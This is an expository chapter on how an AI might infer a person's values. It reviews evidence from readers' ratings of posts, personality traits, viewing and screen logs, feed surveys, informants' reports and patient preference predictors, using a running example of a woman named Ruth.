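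### Readers disagree about the values in a post

Even a careful reader may not find one correct answer to which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans which of Schwartz's 19 narrower values they saw in posts from the social network X. After a short training and a test, each participant rated 30 posts from a pool of 5,211. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for all people in it, and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

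The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.20. This understates their agreement somewhat, because the calculation leaves out cases where neither person saw any value in a post. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's ratings was lower, at 0.17. After extra training on the posts that people agreed about most, it rose to 0.29. Adding a reader's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.33.

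Some of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. If Ruth posted that she was at her desk by seven, an ambitious reader might see achievement, while an anxious one might see personal security.

Epstein and colleagues studied what readers see in a post, not what its writer values. Their personalized model could help an AI choose posts that Ruth would consider kind or respectful. To learn her values from her own posts, an AI would need some evidence of what she meant by them, and other readers' impressions are a poor substitute.

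### From a trait to a value

Traces predict traits better than Boyd and colleagues' word counts predicted values, so it is tempting to predict the trait and convert it. Suppose that traces correlate with a trait at 0.4 and the trait correlates with a value at 0.4. Both numbers are illustrative, though the first is near the top of the range in the meta-analyses. If the traces bear on the value only through the trait, the two correlations multiply:

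0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

With a correlation of 0.16, an AI would correctly pick which of two people scores higher on the value about 55% of the time, compared with 63% for the trait and 50% by chance.

The next table uses measured correlations between traces and traits to show how much correlation would remain between a trace and a value if the trait's correlation with the value were 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

| Traces and trait | Measured correlation | Trait and value at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 |
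|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone logs, agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Phone logs, openness | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Likes, openness (2013) | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Likes, overall figure (2015) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi (2015), in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, combined 60 studies that measured both the Big Five personality traits and Schwartz's values. They found links that were consistent and made theoretical sense, but were generally not large. The links were stronger for traits that concern how people think, such as openness, than for traits that concern how people feel, such as neuroticism. An accurate estimate of how much Ruth worries would therefore be a poor guide to what she values.

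*Motivational Basis of Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of 9,935 people in 14 countries, found that the links between personality traits and values also vary with local conditions, such as scarce resources and restrictive institutions. A formula fitted in one country to estimate values from traits could therefore be wrong in another.

Multiplying the two correlations can give too low an estimate, because questionnaires measure traits with some noise, which lowers both correlations. If the trait scores have a reliability of 0.8, and the traces are related to the value only through the actual trait, the corrected estimate is 0.16 ÷ 0.8, or 0.20.

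Traces may also be direct evidence of a value. If Ruth follows three wildlife charities, that suggests she cares about nature, whatever her openness score. If traces and values can be related other than through the trait, a correlation of 0.4 between traces and the trait and another of 0.4 between the trait and a value are compatible with a correlation between traces and the value anywhere from −0.68 to 1. Finding the actual correlation requires collecting traces and value scores from the same people, as Boyd and colleagues did, and fitting the model to the values themselves.

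An AI that infers values from personality traits can also lose track of its evidence. Ruth's phone is active after midnight, so a model lowers its estimate of her conscientiousness. If the AI assumes that conscientious people care more about security, it also lowers its estimate of how much she values security, which includes health. It might then move her check-up to make room for a meeting, though it had only observed that she uses her phone late at night.

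## Logs of viewing, clicking and computer use

Ruth's streaming service uses software called a recommender system to predict from her viewing log which programmes she will watch next. It can do this without estimating her personality. To infer her values from the same log, an AI must also assume that people want what they choose.

### How a recommender system learns

Star ratings are explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is behaviour such as clicks and viewing time, and there is far more of it because people produce it without answering questions.

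Matrix factorization is a classic way to learn from viewing logs. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each programme, with a 1 where the user watched the programme and a 0 elsewhere. The method then gives each user and each programme a vector, which is a short list of numbers. To predict a user's score for a programme, it multiplies each number in the user's vector by the matching number in the programme's vector and adds the results.

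Suppose that Ruth's vector is (0.9, 0.2), a crime series has (0.8, 0.1) and a documentary about sleep has (0.1, 0.7):

crime series: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

documentary: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.23

The service would therefore offer Ruth the crime series. The method starts with random numbers in the vectors and adjusts them repeatedly to bring the scores closer to the 1s and 0s in the table. If Ruth then watches the documentary, its score will have been too low by 0.77, and a small correction might move her vector to (0.91, 0.25). That would raise the documentary's score to 0.27 and also raise the scores of other programmes with a high second number. Programmes that attract the same people end up with similar vectors, so the service can score a programme that Ruth has never seen.

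The numbers have no labels, so Ruth's 0.9 might reflect a love of suspense or a habit of leaving long series running while she irons. Large platforms now use more complex models that predict many actions at once. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten actions, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. But these models still learn how people respond to what the platform offers them.

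### What the log leaves out

A 0 in the table can mean that Ruth rejected a programme or that she never came across it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a result of this ambiguity. A short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use by making a randomly chosen group of users more likely to see videos, between 1 and 5 a.m., in which celebrities urged them to go to bed. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

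Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos for its algorithm to detect that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the algorithm then recommended more celebrity videos. If Ruth had been in that group, her log would now show a new interest in celebrities and even later nights. An AI reading the log could not tell that a campaign to get her to bed had led to both.

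Luo and colleagues describe this as a better match between users and content, but the match was to what people would watch at three in the morning, which may not be what they wanted for themselves.

The same loop occurs without any campaign. Ruth watches what is at the top of the screen, the service puts more of it there, and the log becomes more one-sided than her tastes. This can affect even choices that look independent, such as which accounts to follow. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the ranking algorithm has already shown them.

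Other gaps come from how people use their accounts, not from the algorithm. If Ruth's nephew watches cartoons on her account every weekend, her vector moves towards cartoons and describes neither of them well. She may also open the app at ten each evening out of habit, or play one more episode on impulse. A longer log won't separate these cases from real enjoyment.

### When more use means less satisfaction

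*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform that only wants its users to be happy can misjudge what they want when it relies on records of their behavior. The paper's model divides a person into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part and counts only the forward-looking part's satisfaction, which is a common normative assumption.

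Suppose Ruth is watching short clips. After each clip, there is a probability q that her forward-looking part is still interested. There is also a probability p that the clip is "moreish", in which case she goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything. While her interest lasts, a clip is worth v to her on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Watching a clip always costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. The averages for one visit are:

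clips watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the clips she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches on impulse after she has had enough. If a visit would leave her worse off on average, she doesn't open the app. The results below use v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Clips on offer | q | p | Clips watched | Satisfaction |
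|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 1.0 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A platform that saw Ruth's visits lengthen from four clips to five couldn't tell whether her satisfaction had risen to 2.5 or fallen to 1. If it kept choosing more moreish clips, her visits would keep lengthening until they gave her no net satisfaction, and then she would suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes.

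Long visits don't prove regret either. Content that makes people want more can also be more valuable to them, and then use and satisfaction rise together up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content that is only moreish to potato chips, and content that is also valuable to salad. A host would be right to refill an empty salad bowl. The model probably overestimates people in one respect, because it assumes they can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile. A real Ruth might keep opening the app even when her visits leave her worse off.

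### Engagement compared with what people say they want

Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter chose for its users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

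Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also picked tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with the most recent tweets. For politics, at least, time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

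Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's survey answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. People may sincerely want such a feed, or they may answer a quick survey as impulsively as they click. With only about 20 tweets to choose from, the feed also couldn't offer much civil disagreement to people who would have welcomed it.

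### Feeds ranked by surveys

Platforms have begun to train their systems on survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people how well the video they just saw matches their interests. When Meta's older rules for inferring interests identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking raised high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports gains in both satisfaction and watch time.

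Few people answer such a survey on any given day, so Meta's model mostly applies what it has learned from other people's answers. The choice of question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions on a large social media platform: whether a video matched the person's interests, whether it was worth their time, and whether they were likely to come back for more like it. Adding the answer about coming back raised the accuracy of predicting next-day use from 78% to 83%, while adding the answer about whether the video was worth their time did not improve it.

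Bakhshi and colleagues therefore built the question about coming back into the platform's ranking. That suits a platform that wants people to return, but it is the wrong choice for an AI acting for Ruth, because she could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return to something she wishes she would stop watching. Whether a video was worth her time is closer to what she values, and because her answer doesn't predict whether she will return, the two questions should be kept separate.

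### Feeds ranked by stated aims and values

People can also describe the feed they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people about what they wanted and used the interviews to create feeds for them. Of these people, 48% preferred the new feed to a baseline feed, while 29% preferred the baseline. Feeds that people configured by hand did no better than the baseline.

Stated aims also need regular updating, as *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found in a ten-day trial on YouTube Shorts. All 15 participants could list what they wanted to see more of or avoid. For eight of them, the system also asked short questions while they scrolled and kept steering the feed towards their answers. The other seven had to remember to refine their lists and steer the feed themselves. The eight refined their lists 11.5 times each on average, while the seven made one refinement between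 them, and one of the seven forgot that the system existed. Content that people had asked for made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of viewing time with continuous help, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% without it.

The differences are large, though the sample is tiny. People watched what they had asked for when it was available, so the feed's selection may explain some of the apparent conflict between their words and behaviour. But many of the requests were for interests such as Beatles history and New York restaurants, which reveal little about what someone would give up for their health.

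*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) scored posts on X directly by users' values. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, from 0 to 6, and each user had a weight from −1 to 1 for every value. A post's score is the sum of its ratings multiplied by the user's weights. Matrix factorization combines numbers in the same way, but here each number corresponds to a named value and the weights come from what people say. If Ruth gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 4 − 1 = 3.

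In the first experiment, 141 people saw their usual feed beside one ranked by a value they had rated highly on Schwartz's questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized the resulting feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider, and 61.5% if they had moved several.

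Among the 47 people who could move all the sliders, the order of posts in the new feed was almost unrelated to the order in the usual one, with a rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values people want to see. But the orders differed partly because the new ranking ignored whether a post's subject interested the reader. People can also recognize a feed without preferring it. The more useful finding for reading a log is that pleasure and novelty were the values expressed most strongly in the usual feeds. A person who simply reads what X offers will therefore leave a record that looks hedonistic.

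### How unsteady people's own ratings are

These tests treat people's answers as the truth, but a person can answer the same question differently the next time. In the Twin-2K-500 retest, the two answers differed by about 0.18 of the scale. If star ratings were as unsteady, one person's two ratings of the same film would differ by about 0.72 of a star on a scale of 1 to 5. If each rating also varied at random around the person's usual one, following a bell curve, a system that predicted Ruth's usual rating exactly would still miss her new ratings by about half a star on average (0.72 ÷ √2 = 0.51). A smaller error on ratings it had already seen would mean it was fitting noise.

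Small changes in the question change the answers further. In Bakhshi and colleagues' data, the correlation within types of content was 0.63 between people's average answers on whether videos were worth their time and on whether they would come back for more. In the slider experiment, the average correlation between a person's slider settings and their own questionnaire scores was 0.39. Some of that mismatch is noise, but people may also want to see different values in a feed from the ones they live by. For example, someone who values achievement may not want to read about other people's promotions.

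### Written claims from screen activity

A viewing log covers one activity, but a computer screen can show a person's messages, calendar, shopping and work. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses what is on the screen to write claims about the person. One model describes the screen, and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then writes the claims, each with reasons and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. When new activity is relevant to an old claim, the system retrieves and revises it.

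One revision shows how easily a system can add a judgement to an observation. The system had noted, with a confidence of 6, that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system changed the claim to say that the user was "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The screen showed the recipes, but calling them a distraction is a normative assumption, since they may have been what the user enjoyed most that day. The system was more confident of this assumption than of its original observation.

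Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on 18 people's last 200 emails and then on five people's screens over five days. The participants judged whether its claims about them were right.

| Source | People | Claims judged right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 18 | 76% | 0.17 |
| Screens | 5 | 79% | 0.28 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Shaikh and colleagues call the confidence levels well calibrated, and every email claim with a confidence of 10 was right. But giving every email claim a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18, almost the same as the system's score. For the screens, giving every claim 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the system's score. Most of the error came from underconfidence in correct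 claims, which is the safer mistake, but an AI couldn't rely on these confidence levels to separate correct claims from wrong ones.

The accuracy figures also combine very different claims. Many were about tasks and circumstances, such as where someone worked or what they were researching, which participants could confirm immediately. Others were closer to values. One was that a person valued their privacy, which would be true of nearly everyone. Another was that a person prioritized communicating with their advisor over other people, but students often do this because an advisor can delay their degree. The 79% success rate across all these claims is therefore not evidence that the system gets values right 79% of the time.

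Some errors came from treating everything that arrived on the computer as evidence about the person, as when the system inferred one participant's interests from a phishing email. Other profiles overemphasized a hobby or a recent purchase, and several participants pointed out that much of their life happened away from the screen. Llama 3.3 is well behind the models of late 2026, and a newer one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still have no record of what happened away from the screen.

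Language models can write similar summaries from viewing records alone. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a model grouped users' recent videos and gave each group a label. In a survey of thousands of Americans, over 80% said that the label summarized the videos very or extremely closely, but fewer (71%) were strongly interested in seeing more on that subject. Common errors included inferring an interest from occasional viewing and keeping interests that people had dropped.

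### The case for behaviour

Despite these gaps, behaviour has an advantage over talk, because it takes more time and effort to fake. Ruth can exaggerate how much she values health in a second, by ticking "very much like me" beside a portrait of a healthy person on a questionnaire. If her log shows that she got up at six three times a week for a year to follow a half-hour exercise video, she has spent 78 hours on it, and hardly anyone would do that just to make a log look good.

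Behaviour can also reveal what people can't put into words. *Bonsai* (2025) let people describe the social media feed they wanted, but participants sometimes struggled to say what they liked or wanted to avoid, and some would rather have pointed to examples. One of Shaikh and colleagues' participants was impressed that the system had detected their habit of outlining new ideas in a particular format, which they had never mentioned to it.

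Kleinberg and colleagues' model helps to identify which behaviour is the best evidence of a person's values. In the model, longer use does mean more satisfaction when people don't act on impulse, and even when they do, their forward-looking self decides whether to open the app. Searching for a film by name is therefore better evidence than letting the next episode start. A choice that Ruth makes repeatedly, knowing the alternatives and giving something up each time, is better still. What she gives up shows how much something matters to her, but not why. If she exercises regularly, for example, she might do it for her health, for her looks or because her doctor frightened her.

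People sometimes perform in their logs too. Barua and colleagues note that people who know an algorithm is tracking them sometimes replay or like videos just to steer its recommendations. Their system automates this by searching for, playing and liking videos in a background tab. If Ruth used it to get more programmes about sleep, her viewing history would fill up with documentaries she had never watched, and another AI reading it could conclude that she had chosen to spend hours on them.

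## Reports by people who know the person, and the test case of medical choices

An informant is someone who knows the person and reports on them, such as Ruth's sister, who says that work has always come first for Ruth. Informants see the person over years and in many settings, mostly away from a screen. Anyone who lived with Ruth, for example, would know that she had never watched those documentaries. Using informants' reports as evidence assumes that the reports depend mainly on the person described, but they also depend on the informants, who have their own values and have often heard the person's own version of events.

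### How well informants agree with the person

To measure agreement, researchers have the person and an informant each fill in the same questionnaire about the person, then correlate the two sets of scores across many pairs. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined earlier studies of personality traits and found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.41 for extraversion. Family members agreed more closely with the person, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.48.

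Psychologists have seldom asked informants about a person's values. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values*, found that informants agreed with people's own ratings of their values nearly as closely as with their ratings of their personality traits. The median correlation was 0.47 for the four broad groups of values in Schwartz's theory and 0.51 for the Big Five traits. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means that informants would put two people in the same order as the people's own scores about 66% of the time. Word counts from Facebook updates were much weaker evidence of values, with every correlation below 0.2.

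The result covers broad groups, though, and an AI often needs something narrower, such as how much Ruth cares about staying healthy.

More informants help, as long as they don't all share the same mistakes. If one informant's report correlates with the self-report at r, and informants' reports correlate with one another at c, then for the average of k informants:

correlation with the self-report = r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c))

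With r at 0.47 and c at 0.4, which is typical for traits, three informants would reach 0.61. If all three know Ruth through the same family stories, c might be 0.8, and they would reach only 0.50.

A sister's report can also agree with Ruth's description of herself without being accurate, because the sister may be repeating what Ruth has told her for thirty years.

### What other people see, and what they project

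Researchers need a third measure to find out who is right when the two disagree. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire compared how 165 people behaved in a series of tests with their ratings of themselves and with ratings by their friends and by strangers. People were the best judges of their own neuroticism, friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, and all three groups did about equally well on extraversion. Vazire's explanation is that worry is hard to see from outside, while people find it hard to be objective about whether they are clever. She studied traits rather than values, but the same reasoning suggests that Ruth knows best why she stays late at work, and that her sister may be a better judge of whether she is as generous as she believes.

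Informants can also predict what someone will do better than that person can. Connelly and Hülsheger (2012), in *A Narrower Scope or a Clearer Lens for Personality?*, collected ratings of 97 people from 291 raters. Their ratings predicted job performance better than the people's self-ratings did, even when the raters knew them only outside work. Earlier meta-analyses suggested that what only colleagues noticed added little to what all raters agreed on, except for openness. An AI should therefore give more weight to a view of Ruth that several informants share than to one person's striking theory about her.

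Self-flattery doesn't seem to explain why informants sometimes do better. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, found that average self-ratings and average informant ratings differed by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Friends can also flatter, as in one study where people rated their friends more favourably on all five traits than the friends rated themselves.

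The same study found evidence of projection, which is when an informant assumes that the other person is like them. Friends assumed that they were similar in agreeableness when they were not. Researchers detect this by estimating how much an informant's rating depends on the person and how much on the informant's own score. For example, suppose that the sister's rating of how much Ruth values achievement is:

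0.5 × Ruth's score + 0.3 × the sister's own score

Both scores are in standard deviations from the average, and the weights are invented. If Ruth is average and her sister is two standard deviations above average, the sister will rate Ruth 0.6 above average. An AI that knew the sister's own values could correct for this, but it shouldn't remove all the apparent similarity, because sisters are often alike.

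Informants also rely on what people in general are like. In *Preference Prediction in Couples*, 2,854 Germans who lived with their partners predicted each other's liking for common foods. They predicted likes better than dislikes, and extreme or stereotypical tastes better than moderate or unusual ones. Like a digital twin, a partner can therefore be least reliable about the preferences that distinguish the person from everyone else.

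### Choosing treatment for someone who cannot speak

Suppose Ruth has a severe stroke, and her doctors ask her sister whether Ruth would want a ventilator to keep her alive. The sister is now a surrogate, someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not make key treatment decisions when they were needed.

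According to most accounts of medical ethics, surrogates should first look for wishes that the patient expressed, ideally in an advance directive, a document in which people set out the treatment they would want. If there are none, surrogates should use the patient's values and past decisions to work out what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. They should choose whatever is in the patient's best interests only when they know too little to do that.

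Researchers test substituted judgment on people who can still answer for themselves. The patient reads a description of an illness and a treatment, such as permanent confusion and a feeding tube, and says whether they would want the treatment. The surrogate reads the same description separately and predicts the patient's answer. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match. The usual estimate is about 68%, from a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler.

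Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed later studies as well and found a median of 71%, but with results ranging from 33% to 100%. Accuracy depended heavily on the illness, even within a single study:

| What surrogates had to predict | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choices if the patient had cognitive impairment | 2,750 | 87% |
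| Choices if the patient were in pain | 2,750 | 74% |
| Choices in severe dementia | 235 | 71% |
| Choices after a stroke | 235 | 36% |
| Choices in the patient's current health | 60 | 51% |
| Choices with cancer | 60 | 30% |

The studies used different questionnaires, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable. Among the 235 pairs, surrogates who were fairly good at predicting choices in dementia were poor at predicting them after a stroke. They were more often wrong when they and the patient disagreed about the quality of life in that condition. This looks like projection, since a surrogate who finds a condition unbearable may assume the patient would too.

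In one of the studies, researchers asked about values directly. Among 267 pairs, family carers generally knew which values mattered to the person but significantly underestimated the importance of 16 out of 24. They could have ranked the values roughly correctly and still given them too little weight in a decision.

The 68% also needs a baseline. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance. That seems too harsh for yes/no questions, where a coin flip would score 50%. Always guessing the most common answer is a tougher baseline. If 65% of patients would refuse a ventilator in some condition, a stranger who always answered "refuse" would score 65%, and knowing Ruth for thirty years would improve her sister's accuracy by three percentage points over the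 stranger's.

### What talking beforehand adds

Clayton and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether surrogates judge patients' wishes more accurately when patients have told them what they want. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, surrogates had 1.89 times the odds of being right if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail. For a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, this would mean about 74%. A smaller study by the same lead researcher also found a large benefit. But in a study of 2,750 pairs, discussions were associated with less uncertainty among surrogates but not with fewer errors, and a later analysis of the same number of pairs also found no gain in accuracy.

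All of these studies compared pairs who had talked with pairs who hadn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, couples who discuss dying may already know each other better. What the pairs said probably matters too. Ruth's sister couldn't tell from "I wouldn't want to be a burden" whether two weeks on a ventilator would count as a burden.

In one small study, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher made more accurate predictions than those who didn't. In another, with just 14 patient-surrogate pairs, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Though the study was small, it suggests that some errors occur because surrogates and patients picture the illness differently. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference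 Predictors* concludes that no method reliably improves surrogates' accuracy.

Talking reduced uncertainty without reducing errors, so an AI that collects informants' reports should be wary of their confidence. If Ruth's sister says she is sure because they once talked about it, her certainty is weak evidence that she is right. It would be more useful to know what Ruth said and about which illness. Experience can also mislead informants. In the 1998 study, surrogates who had dealt with life-sustaining treatment before had less than half the odds of being right that other surrogates had, perhaps because they were thinking of their own experience.

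### Preferences that change

Patients may later change the preferences that surrogates try to predict. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research in which only 70% of end-of-life preferences were stable over time, even among patients with advance directives. A prediction that was correct when Ruth was 50 could therefore be wrong by the time anyone needs it. The 70% figure isn't directly comparable with surrogates' 68% accuracy, because surrogates and patients usually answer at about the same time, while the 70% measures change over a longer period.

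*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which fifteen people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them by working through five scenarios. Nine of them revised at least one preference along the way. Their lifestyle preferences stayed the same, but their treatment goals and the trade-offs they would accept between pain, cost and survival changed. One participant cut both trade-off ratings from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be burdensome.

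With 15 people, this is only suggestive, but it fits the distinction between lasting values and preferences that new facts can change. An AI that stored only a person's latest answer about resuscitation would have a preference that could change and would miss the more lasting values.

Mistaken beliefs affect treatment preferences too. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed a national survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. People who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. The survey can't show whether the belief or the preference came first, since people who want resuscitation may prefer to think that it works. But if Ruth says yes to resuscitation because she believes most patients recover, accurately predicting her answer may still lead to treatment she would refuse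 if she knew the odds.

### Machines compared with surrogates

In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed that a statistical model, the Patient Preference Predictor, could help. It would use a survey of many people about hypothetical treatments to find how answers vary with age, sex, religion and so on, and then estimate what a particular patient would want. Doctors and families could use the estimate as one more thing to discuss, as a default that a surrogate can overrule, or as a default that they follow unless there is a compelling reason not to. The last use requires far more accuracy than the first.

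Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working patient preference predictor, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing. They compared how well a demographic, a clinical and a personalized model predicted whether people wanted resuscitation. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, which was higher than the accuracy of participants' partners and slightly above the usual estimate of surrogates' accuracy.

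This accuracy, like the surrogates', should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If 60% of people wanted resuscitation, for example, all the information about the individual would add at most 11 percentage points. The survey recorded what people said they wanted, even when they overestimated their chances, so the models learned to predict those answers too.

Language models can use a patient's earlier choices to predict others. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on a discrete choice experiment in which patients repeatedly chose between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate test, its accuracy was 53%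 with five earlier choices, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 64% with ten. Adding more choices beyond ten helped little.

Cheng and colleagues generated the 50 synthetic patients from real patients' answers, which makes the test simpler than real life, where a frightening scan or a persuasive relative can change a patient's choice. A follow-up by the same group, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), used 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4's accuracy was 75.5% when given one earlier choice and 80.0% when given five. Most of that accuracy may not reflect individual preferences, because nearly anyone would prefer a kidney that works well for longer and arrives sooner. The rise of 4.5 points is better evidence that GPT-4 learned something about the individual.

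*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), another test involving kidneys, had a different result. People decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions brought little or no consistent improvement in predicting the others, but a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted the rest with 82.4% accuracy, or 76.1% in a version that allowed for indecision. The decisions evidently contained a good deal of information about the person's moral views that the language models failed to use. GPT-4o had the same problem with 200 answers from the World Values Survey. A simple model fitted to Ruth's answers may therefore be a better start for predicting her choices than a long prompt, at least when the new choices have the same form as the old ones.

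### Predicting from a digital footprint

Most people never answer 20 questions about treatment, so Earp and colleagues proposed a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, in 2024. Developers would fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on material about one patient. This could include the patient's emails, blog posts, medical records, purchases, answers to hypothetical questions and, if necessary, what relatives say about the patient. Developers could give some sources more influence by training the model on them more times. Doctors would then ask the model what the patient would want.

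The proposal answers an objection to the earlier predictor, which is that a decision about Ruth should rest on her own reasons and not on what women of her age usually choose. But Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that fine-tuning fails to deliver this. Her argument has two branches:

1. If the patient's records contain evidence that bears on the decision, the family and doctors can read that evidence, so they don't need the model.
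2. If the records contain no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data, so it is guessing from other people after all.

In the first case, Marchegiani argues, the model is also worse than the original records. Fine-tuning discards when Ruth said something, to whom, and whether she was joking. In the second case, the model is misleading as well as unhelpful, because it will answer in Ruth's style whether or not it has any information about her views. One of Marchegiani's examples is a model that predicts that a patient would refuse life support because they order Chinese food and watch horror films. Such a prediction might be right, but only because those habits correlate with refusing life support among other people.

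She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The relatives and doctors would interpret the statements.

Her case against fine-tuning is strong. The first branch is less convincing, because evidence can be relevant to a decision without settling it. Suppose the retriever finds three passages about Ruth: she once wrote that she would hate to depend on anyone, she nursed an aunt through a stroke and called it the best year of their friendship, and she asked a doctor about rehabilitation. Someone still has to infer from these whether she would want the ventilator. Marchegiani counts remarks about risk and religious or cultural values as relevant evidence, so she can't expect the passages always to contain an answer. Whether relatives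 would interpret them better than a model is an empirical question, and relatives are wrong about a third of the time even with far more evidence than three passages.

The two proposals can also be combined. A language model could read the retrieved passages with their dates, make a prediction and quote the lines that support it. This would preserve the context and let the family check whether the quotations justify the prediction. Some evidence could still be missing, so the system would also need to be able to answer "unknown".

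Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared. They concede that language models are sensitive to wording and that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a P4. But they see no reason in principle why these problems can't be solved, and they point out that the framing of a question also sways human surrogates. They want experiments to decide the matter.

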